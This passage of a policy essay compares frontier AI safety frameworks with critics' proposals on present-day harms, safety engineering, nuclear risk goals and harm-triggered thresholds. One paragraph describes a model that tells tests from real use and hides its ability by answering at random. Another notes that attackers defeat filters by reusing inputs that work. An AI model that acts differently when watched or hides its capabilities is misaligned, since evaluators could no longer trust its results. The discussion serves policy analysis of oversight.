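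Raji and colleagues wanted officials to use these powers, so they and the companies agree that much of the law already exists, but they disagree about how well it works. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop a practice, but under its main power it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually negotiates a long-term settlement and can fine the company for breaking it. Under warranty law, a buyer recovers roughly the price of the product, which is little use to someone wrongly accused because of software that a state agency bought.

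Product liability was largely untested for software when Raji and colleagues wrote. No case over defective software had led to a verdict, and courts had doubted whether software counts as a product. Raji and colleagues thought the basic failures they described should be easier cases than obscure bugs, because a company should never have shipped a system that does not do its job. The Raine family's suit relies partly on product liability.

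Discrimination law is slow even for people who learn that software rejected them. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, claiming its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. More than two years after he sued, no court had ruled on whether the software discriminates.

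The reply is much weaker for military uses. Consumer law does not protect a civilian whom a foreign army has put on a target list. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the United States restricted the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries but did not extend the restriction to AI models trained on such data. A developer's usage policy might forbid targeting, but the developer can change it to win a military contract.

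Companies could also check their own products more thoroughly. Raji and colleagues recommend internal audits and the hazard analyses that aircraft makers use. They add that conflicts of interest make self-regulation far from adequate, partly because companies rarely share the results of internal audits.

Most of these laws apply after a product has hurt someone. Like a usage policy, they do not commit a developer in advance to hold back its next model if the last one did damage. The division of labour also assumes that someone is responsible for each part. In the flood example, one regulator might deal with the benefits software and another with the fake voices, and both could do their jobs properly without anyone being responsible for the 6,000 deaths.

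The reply therefore works best when a broken product has an identifiable seller and its victims know what happened to them. It works less well for hidden discrimination and hardly at all for military customers or accumulated damage.

### Whether catastrophic risk displaces other work

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. Whittaker and Raji had said similar things that summer. All three were discussing warnings of extinction in general, not capability thresholds, and nearly all the available evidence has the same limitation.

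The best test of the public's reaction is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

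Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate those harms lower. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate risks. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

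| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

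Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to a distraction effect, although only one is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The headlines did work as warnings, since they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale. Even so, people in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

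This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least for the duration of a survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If they are right, such warnings do little to draw the public's attention away from other harms.

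*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the Hoes and Gilardi experiments by treating them as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

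The ratings could not have settled that question, because participants did not have to choose between risks. They could give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, while a minister with a fixed budget or a parliament with time for one AI bill has to prioritise. The participants also came from online survey panels, and the people who allocate research funding and draft laws may respond quite differently to a warning signed by leading scientists.

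Research output is closer to what the critics are worried about. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for work on AI safety up to November 1, 2023, and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that go wrong when their data are messy or unusual. Papers that directly discuss existential risk made up only part of the smallest group, which dealt with undesirable behaviour.

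The review concludes that safety research covers a wide range of practical problems with current systems, so existential risk had evidently not taken over the peer-reviewed literature by late 2023. Beyond that, the review provides little evidence about displacement. It left out forum posts and most preprints and company research, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Its search terms included "robust", which brings in papers on technical problems such as classifying noisy images. Those papers do not address social harms such as discrimination in hiring, so the review does not show whether work on social harms grew or shrank. The search also closed about six weeks after Anthropic published the first framework, too early for any framework to have had an effect.

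One government body did drop a present-day harm from its work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government narrowed the institute's remit even though, in the second Hoes and Gilardi experiment nine months earlier, reading about extinction had not consistently made the 1,500 British participants less worried about immediate harms.

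The change clearly shows an institution choosing between harms, but it is poor evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. The institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit, and both are present-day harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee had earlier called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers. The near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. That list is much closer to the institute's new remit than to the concerns of the Algorithmic Justice League. In Britain, a preference for security over fairness seems to explain the change at least as well as a preference for the distant future over the present.

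Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The American executive order issued a few days earlier covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as weapons. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. None of this shows what the critics would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Finding that out would require tracking budgets, staff and legislation over several years and comparing places where catastrophic risk dominated the debate with places where it did not.

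If capability thresholds displace other work, they probably do so through legislation. GovAI reports that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework is setting its own priorities, but a legislature that builds on the framework may copy the omission without debating it. The thresholds required by California's law cover only catastrophic capabilities. But the EU's AI Act also regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants, which shows that a legislature can borrow the companies' method without accepting their choice of harms.

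## The safety engineers' case that capability is the wrong thing to measure

The safety engineers among the critics object to the method of frontier safety frameworks as well as their scope, so adding discrimination or military targeting to a framework would not satisfy them. In their field, calling a system safe requires knowing what people will use it for, what could go wrong in that use, and how much harm society is prepared to accept. A model's score on a capability test provides none of this information. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes this case at length, with armed forces as its main example.

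### From tolerance to threshold to safety case

Khlaaf and Myers West describe a process in which society settles its risk tolerance, analysts turn that into a risk threshold, and engineers then build a safety case to show that a particular system stays within the threshold. The order matters because a safety case is an argument that a system meets a target, so someone must set the target first.

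Engineers in safety-critical industries can express such a target as a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which limits how often a protective system may fail when it is needed.

| Level | Permitted failures, as a share of demands | Factor by which the system reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
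| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every five years, and that without a relief valve the tank would burst and kill workers. The authorities will accept at most one burst in a thousand years. The valve must make bursts 200 times rarer, so it may fail in at most one of every 200 pressure rises, or 0.5 per cent. That puts it in SIL 2. The safety case has to show that this valve, on this tank, fails no more often than that. If the company moved the valve to a tank where the pressure rose every week, the valve would work just as well, but the tank would burst about once every four years.

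Frontier safety frameworks set no figure comparable to the 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's current policy recommends that a developer past a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. An engineer could not tell from those words whether the acceptable chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or one in a million. Khlaaf and Myers West took their examples from earlier frameworks, which had the same gap. One example was the claim that models would not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which gave neither a probability nor a definition of catastrophe.

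Nuclear experts were more specific when they also had little information. In 1976, a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested that a reactor should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious accident. It defined "serious" as having consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

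Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse Google DeepMind of taking the steps in the wrong order. Its framework referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case", which meant using a safety case to help set the target it should have shown the system met. The framework also listed safety cases among its mitigations, whereas engineers use them to look for hazards and show that the measures against those hazards are good enough.

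Their broader complaint is that the companies skipped the first two steps and went straight to capabilities. Koessler and colleagues share that complaint but still favour capability thresholds, provided companies derive them from a stated limit on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object more strongly to capability tests, because a capability is not a hazard in any particular setting. They accept that such tests can be useful when engineers apply systematic safety thinking to them, as Khlaaf did in her work with OpenAI.

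Nuclear regulators also use surrogates. The NRC's safety goals concern deaths, but deaths are hard to estimate, so it set secondary goals for events inside the plant. Damage to the reactor core, the surrogate for cancer deaths, should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release of radioactivity, the surrogate for immediate deaths, should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, the NRC derived these figures to leave a margin below the main goals. A capability threshold could work in the same way, but the AI companies chose this surrogate without stating a goal, whereas the NRC had said what its surrogates stood for.

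### Who may accept a risk

Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument about who should set the goal on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and then on commercial nuclear power. In 1976 Starr and two colleagues divided decisions about risk into two parts. Experts estimate how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. Public bodies decide whether to accept that risk, because that decision depends on what people value. Starr considered it a sign of autocracy when a society handed both jobs to its technical experts.

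By that standard, an AI company that chooses its own threshold takes over a decision that belongs to the public. It decides how many deaths other people should tolerate, and those people cannot refuse. Khlaaf and Myers West call developer-set tolerances undemocratic for this reason. Their objection would hold even if the company's experts were honest and their estimates were perfect.

Khlaaf and Myers West also make a more debatable argument about which risks the companies care about. Starr distinguished two scales. On the individual scale, harm counts for more when it is concentrated on one person, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The societal scale, in its modern form, concerns the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Starr thought autocracies and military organisations gave too much weight to the societal scale because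 they wanted to preserve the regime, while democracies used both. Khlaaf and Myers West see a similar shift toward the societal scale in American AI policy, with its talk of an arms race with China.

The NRC's history does not support treating extra concern about mass death as a mark of autocracy. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed limits on both individual and societal risk. The committee also gave somewhat more weight to deaths in a rare, large accident than to the same number of deaths spread over many small ones. An AI company that worries most about pandemics is making a similar judgement, though a much more lopsided one.

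The same history does support the claim that the public should have a say in that judgement. NRC describes setting the criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". Experts proposed the first numbers, but they could not adopt them on their own. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with industry, public interest groups and universities, and asked for public comment on a draft in 1982. Under the draft, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant. The limit for cancer deaths was also 0.1 per cent, for people within 50 miles.

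Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents in 1954 without defining it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk from a commercial reactor. Regulators approved plants on conservative assumptions and several layers of protection. They issued their final safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Experts had proposed numerical limits on accident risk since at least 1967, but reactors ran for decades before the regulator formally adopted any. That weakens the idea that an agreed tolerance must always come first. But reactor builders needed a licence from a public body, unlike most AI developers.

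Khlaaf and Myers West accept that society may need years or decades to agree on tolerances for AI. Until then, they say armed forces should keep the existing military standards. They offer no equivalent for a company that is about to release a general-purpose model and has no public standard to apply, which is the gap if-then commitments were meant to fill.

Starr's views also fit their argument less well than they suggest. By 1981 he was at EPRI, and the NRC reports that he wanted safety goals to rely heavily on the nuclear industry's economic self-interest. An accident that destroys a reactor ruins its owner's investment even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. Starr wanted the NRC to set requirements for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings, and to check that owners were acting in their own financial interest. This reasoning hardly applies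 to AI companies, though, because a company whose model helps a terrorist still has the model afterwards.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's numbers as an example of a publicly reasoned threshold. His upper bound was 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths per million people, which he equated with the risks of everyday life. His design target was 10^-8, which they convert in a footnote to 0.1 deaths per million. The correct figure is 0.01. The error did not start with them, since it also appears in the abstract of Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) and in the NRC's history. Starr called the target about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. If he put that risk at one in a million, he intended 10^-8.

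The slip doesn't affect their argument, but it shows that people can repeat a precise but wrong number for more than forty years. The gap between Starr's two figures is more informative. His target is 10,000 times stricter than his upper bound because he wanted a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

Public bodies can also skip the steps that Khlaaf and Myers West want them to take. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that a US federal bill on frontier AI contains no requirement to reduce catastrophic risk below a given level. In 2026 the US administration acted against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, through a letter whose meaning the two sides dispute. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a proper process would have had a stated threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision.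 He was arguing against the shutdown, but the safety engineers ask similar things of companies.

### What a model cannot know about its use

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). They write that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that gets the reader to open a malicious link or attachment. The email's text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Because the harmful part is the webpage or file, which the model isn't given, the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails at all.

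A propagandist can likewise ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content was 50 times more influential than false content in increasing vaccine hesitancy. They also argue that most questions from a terrorist developing a biological weapon would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping.

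The safety engineers would therefore place most defences at the target of an attack. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also monitor accounts, which is easier than judging each request separately because hundreds of queries from one user reveal more about the user's purpose. After an attack, analysts can use it as evidence of what the user intended.

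Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting. He thought blanket statements that exclude either were unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor lend this some support by making exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

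They originally made another exception for sexual images of adults created without consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model cannot know who has consented. They still considered refusing to generate any nudity a worthwhile trade-off. Refusing to generate nudity from photographs of real people would probably have prevented some of what Grok's users did around the start of 2026, even though Grok could not have known who had consented.

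How much the missing context matters therefore depends on how much honest users lose when a model refuses everyone. Refusing all requests for emails would make a model nearly useless, while honest users lose very little if it refuses all requests to undress strangers. Biology is harder because it includes both kinds of request. Few people need step-by-step help making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, but many need help growing cells.

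Defences outside the model also have a weakness. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the company's monitoring. The company cannot know in advance who the thief will be or what they will want, but it can find out what the model is able to do. Treating danger as partly a property of the model is therefore easiest to justify when a company is deciding how well to guard the weights or whether to publish them. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each kind fails in its own ways when used alone.

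Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to measuring capabilities. They want red teams to find out what new things attackers can do with AI, such as automating a whole cyberattack from scanning the victim's social media to hiding the traces, so that defenders have early warning. If-then commitments also use capability as a warning, and the two sides differ mainly over how to respond to it. Karnofsky would restrict the developer until it has safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly prepare the people and systems under attack.

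In 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to make public, particularly because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Two months later, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts, it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. On Anthropic's account, the model's abilities called for caution, and the guardrails made it possible to release a version. Stratechery has some sympathy with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, and a release decision alone cannot show whether they are right.

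### Failure rates for events that have never happened

A SIL is useful because testers can check whether a system meets it. To be 95 per cent confident that a valve fails on no more than 0.5 per cent of demands, they need about 600 consecutive demands without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a system reaches SIL 4, they need about 30,000. The tests must also resemble the demands the system will face in use.

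Nobody can test an AI safeguard against real attempts to start a pandemic. Simulated attempts help, but real attackers are not a random sample, because they search for an input that works and then reuse it. A filter that blocks 9,999 out of 10,000 harmful requests appears to meet SIL 4, but it may fail every time against an attacker who has found such an input.

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of rare events. They broke an accident down into failures of parts, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined them. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands, both should fail together once in 10,000. That holds only if the failures are independent, and an earthquake could disable both pumps at once. In 1980, the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that reactor cores would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years of operation, given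 the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised the assumptions behind such estimates. Analysts assumed that plants always met safety requirements, although reports of violations exceeded a thousand a year. They treated reactor pressure vessels as incapable of failing, although brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. The group also found that analysts assumed workers made fewer mistakes than operating experience showed. A very low estimate of risk may therefore reflect the analyst's assumptions more than the plant's actual safety.

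Regulators continued to use numbers but relied on them less. The NRC's advisers wrote in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and that quantitative goals could still serve as yardsticks for that judgement. In 1980 they proposed separate limits on damage to the fuel and on the release of radioactive material once damage had occurred. If the estimate for fuel damage was badly wrong, the limit on releases would still provide some protection.

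There is even less data on how a chatbot could lead to a pandemic, and many of the steps are human decisions. If Anthropic replaced "a strong argument" with a one-in-a-million limit, nobody could check whether its models met the limit. The number might even do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. So the engineers have a stronger case when they ask for a stated goal than when they ask for proof that a system meets it. A government could say what yearly chance of a catastrophe it would accept, even if no one could verify precisely that a system met that goal. People could then argue about whether a given capability threshold was strict enough, which is difficult when the threshold is not tied to a stated level of risk.

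In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr observed that society had usually found acceptable balances between benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. This method is useless if the first error is an engineered pandemic, but it can be used for chatbots and hiring tools, where errors are already occurring.

### From military systems to consumer products

Khlaaf and Myers West wrote mainly about war, where the consequences of an unreliable model are easiest to see. They had better evidence on general-purpose models than Khlaaf and colleagues had in 2024. By early 2025 the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military was using such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, and researchers had found that models were less accurate in Arabic. The resulting text could feed into other systems that help select targets.

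Errors accumulate along such a chain. If transcription, translation and identification were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Some errors come from the setting, regardless of how capable the model is. An Israeli algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but the data missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had no phone.

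Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower standards in the military could spread to policing, energy and border control, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other. The influence is real, but they present the spread as a danger, not as something that has happened. In its statement on the paper, the AI Now Institute asks for rigorous standards in "safety-critical or military applications", which excludes most consumer products. The paper's argument for preserving existing standards also has less force for these products, since a general-purpose chatbot has no long-established safety standard to weaken.

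A safety case is also difficult to write for a system without a defined use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no one certifies a generic vehicle. A chatbot that writes code, plans holidays and talks to distressed teenagers is close to a generic vehicle. Its developer could not write one safety case for all those uses, but could write one for a single use, such as conversations with people who mention suicide, and say what the chatbot must do in them.

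For a use like that, the engineers' method works better than it does for pandemics. Suppose people in crisis begin 100,000 conversations a week with a chatbot. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 and found 50 dangerous replies, they could estimate the failure rate at roughly 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. They would first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous reply, and most such replies would not lead to a death. But they would be counting events that had occurred, which no one can do for an engineered pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor make a compatible point about flawed legal and medical advice. They leave such advice outside their main argument because they think studying the model does make sense there, and they mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about elections.

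A low failure rate may still be unacceptable in a product with that many users. Performance within the SIL 2 range would mean between 100 and 1,000 dangerous replies every week. Some people would compare that with how often human counsellors give dangerous advice, or with having nobody to talk to at night. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison is more reasonable for a consumer who has no better option, but it wouldn't settle how many dangerous replies are too many. No public body has given chatbot developers a figure.

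## Proposals to add triggers for present-day harm

Some researchers agree that capability thresholds leave out too much but think the if-then form is sound. They would add conditions, so that evidence of discrimination could oblige a developer to act, as evidence of a weapons capability does. The most detailed list is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to toxic content and economic disruption.

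A test score, an audit of outcomes or an observed incident could trip such a threshold. A test score comes from running the model on prepared questions, usually before release. An audit of outcomes counts what has happened to people since a system came into use, such as how many women and how many men a hiring tool has rejected. An observed incident is a single event, such as a death or a wrongful arrest, that someone has connected to the system. Audits and incidents mostly provide evidence after release, so a trigger based on them can protect later users but not the earliest ones.

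### From malicious use to gradual harm

The centre's first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit. Raman and colleagues then took comments by email and held an online workshop in December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. They widened the draft's scope in response to the comments and the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice. They now thought insidious harm was most likely to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems working in critical areas. Their examples were automation and large-scale discrimination that cause widespread economic losses and deepen existing inequality.

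The critics had some influence on this change. The revised paper cites Khlaaf and colleagues' warning that specialised thresholds can draw effort away from current hazards, and Raji and colleagues' point that a model's limitations, as well as its abilities, can cause harm.

Raman and colleagues call a risk intolerable if it could seriously damage public safety or human rights, worsen inequality, cause heavy economic losses, or bring about "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may result from deliberate misuse, a system failure, an unintended chain of events or several failures at once. The model does not have to cause the harm directly, a requirement that Kasirzadeh criticized in Anthropic's first policy. But almost any popular product changes some people's values in ways that others find unwelcome, so a company cannot use this definition to decide which models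 to hold back.

Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society estimate how severe the gradual harms are, regulators decide how much is acceptable, and developers keep their models below that level. The safety engineers recommend a similar order, but Raman and colleagues would not wait for society to agree on how much harm it will tolerate. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds now, set low enough to leave a margin for error.

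### The proposed thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds most relevant to present-day harm and classifies them by what would trigger them. The classification is not part of the Berkeley paper.

| Harm | Condition | What would trip it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes | Test score together with an audit of outcomes |
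| Toxic content | The model complies with requests for illegal content | Test score or observed incident |
| Toxic content | Output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Observed incident |
| Misinformation | False output causes immediate severe harm that faster spread could worsen | Observed incident |
| Economic disruption | Systems can displace many jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups with no means to subsist | Audit of outcomes |

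The threshold for discrimination is the most developed of these. Auditors would test the model for bias and regularly compare outcomes between demographic groups. Raman and colleagues write that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, but only if the audit also examines combinations of characteristics.

Suppose a hiring tool considers 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and shortlists 35 of the Black women and 50 from each of the other groups. It therefore shortlists 42.5 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio between the rates for Black and white applicants is also 0.85, so the tool passes on both sex and race. But it shortlists Black women at only 0.7 times the rate of white men, a disparity that an audit of sex and race separately would miss.

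The part of the threshold that depends on testing is weaker. Raman and colleagues suggest that a bias score could run from zero to one and take account of context, since a deliberate bias can sometimes correct an older one. But they do not specify the "acceptable industry standards" that a model must meet. If every developer's model were equally biased, that level of bias might become the standard.

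A model crosses the threshold for toxic content if it complies with requests for illegal material. Grok would probably have crossed it around the start of 2026, at least where the people in the sexualised images were children. But Raman and colleagues themselves consider virtually all safeguards unreliable and easy to get around, so almost any model would cross the threshold if it were read literally. A workable version would need a rate, such as the share of illegal requests that succeed within an hour of trying.

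The other condition for toxic content has the opposite problem. To justify including this category, the paper cites a user who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. One such death is not large-scale violence, and people could argue about whether it violates human rights. Even if a court accepted everything the Raine family alleges about ChatGPT, the case might not meet the threshold.

### Misinformation and the problem of lost tolerance

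Raman and colleagues devote one case study to misinformation, by which they mean false information that people share without intending to deceive. Much of it comes from ordinary behaviour by language models, which make up facts, agree with whatever the user seems to believe, or fail to correct a mistake in the question. They cite Khatun and Brown's finding that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, agreed with incorrect statements between 4.8 and 26 per cent of the time.

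A false statement does no damage until somebody relies on it, so an assessor would need to know how often the model is wrong, what people use it for and how widely its answers spread. To assess errors, Raman and colleagues recommend checking calibration, that is, whether a model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident. They note that calibration can fail when users ask about things unlike the training data.

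To measure reach, they point to the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to judge covert influence campaigns. Its categories range from material that stays within one community on one platform to material that provokes a policy response. They would also treat irreversible effects as more severe than reversible ones. Their example of an intolerable case is false information about vaccines during a pandemic, which could injure the person who believes it and prolong the pandemic for everyone else.

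They ask whether it is already too late to set this threshold. They write that less than a decade ago the answer might have been a resounding yes, but people's tolerance seems to have grown as social media became part of daily life. This is a good argument for writing harm triggers down early. If nobody records what level of harm would be unacceptable, people may get used to each increase and never demand action.

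### Thresholds that come too late

The economic threshold would be of little use as written. It requires that an AI system be able to displace many jobs, that measures such as a basic income be absent, and that large groups become impoverished as a result. A developer cannot introduce a basic income, and several companies' products would probably have contributed to the job losses. The harm would also have happened by the time an audit confirmed the poverty.

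This conflicts with Raman and colleagues' aim of preventing intolerable harm instead of responding to it. The misinformation threshold has the same problem, because it refers to output that is already causing severe harm. Their general advice to act at a "substantial" increase in risk, well before it becomes severe, suggests a remedy. They did not write an economic trigger of this kind, but one might be an early rise in unemployment in the occupations where a company's product does most of the work.

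They are more precise about deception, which a laboratory test can measure. They propose that a model should count as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They have little confidence in the figure, since a model could hide what it knows by answering at random. For misinformation, they offer only a template, in which a regulator or company would fill in the percentages for reach and engagement.

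An if-then commitment must also state what a developer will do when a threshold is crossed, and the paper's list of thresholds does not specify this for each harm. Raman and colleagues write that "not all thresholds warrant an immediate halt in development or deployment", and that some may instead call for closer risk management. If tests for a weapons capability are good enough, crossing the threshold could require a halt to either. For misinformation, a developer might have to keep the model out of certain uses, or add safeguards whenever the risk rises substantially.

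This makes sense for harms that depend on how a model is used. An error rate that rarely causes serious harm in advice about house plants could injure many people in medical advice. For health care, Raman and colleagues mention a common product standard that requires testers to be 95 per cent confident that a device is 95 per cent reliable. A model could meet it by correctly answering 59 randomly chosen questions in a row, although one in twenty of its answers might still be wrong.

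They contrast this with the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement for emergency injectors. They give the requirement as 99.99 per cent reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but 99.99 per cent would allow one in 10,000. Either figure would be far stricter than the general standard, which supports their view that each use needs its own threshold.

A milder response addresses the worry that harm triggers would take a useful product off the market over every fault. But it also makes it easier for a developer to keep its promise without changing much, because "closer risk management" could mean withdrawing a model from hospitals or adding a warning to a manual. Karnofsky's weapons example specified what had to be true before a developer could deploy the model. A discrimination trigger could be equally specific. A developer could, for example, promise to stop supplying a model for recruitment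 until an outside audit put the ratio back between 0.8 and 1.2. Whether anyone could measure and enforce this is a separate question.

### A blueprint for governments

In September 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics, called for a similar plan for governments, a "blueprint" that would match conditions in society to possible policy responses. The conditions could be specific capabilities or specific demonstrated harms. The group included Narayanan and the Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang. They wrote during a dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law on frontier models that the governor later vetoed.

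Much like Karnofsky, Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that people who disagree about how likely AI is to increase cyberattacks can still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted the blueprint's "striking resemblance" to if-then commitments. But the blueprint would guide governments rather than depend on companies' promises, and demonstrated harm would count from the start. Bommasani and colleagues wanted both laboratory tests for early warning and a system for reporting harm after release. They would study discrimination, scams and sexual images made without consent alongside biological weapons and extreme risks.

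The proposal set four milestones. Researchers would classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each compared with existing technology such as search engines, classify the available policies, and then produce the blueprint. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) called these milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", with no clear test for when one had been reached. A large database of AI risks, the AI Risk Repository, already existed when the proposal appeared and arguably met the first milestone. The last two essentially described the early stages of regulation, which several governments had begun.

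The criticism is fair, because the proposal paired no condition with a response and only planned meetings at which people might write such pairs. Transformer proposed a more definite arrangement, a law requiring companies to adopt and follow if-then commitments without dictating their contents. That would deal with the complaint that the commitments are voluntary, but a company could still leave out discrimination.

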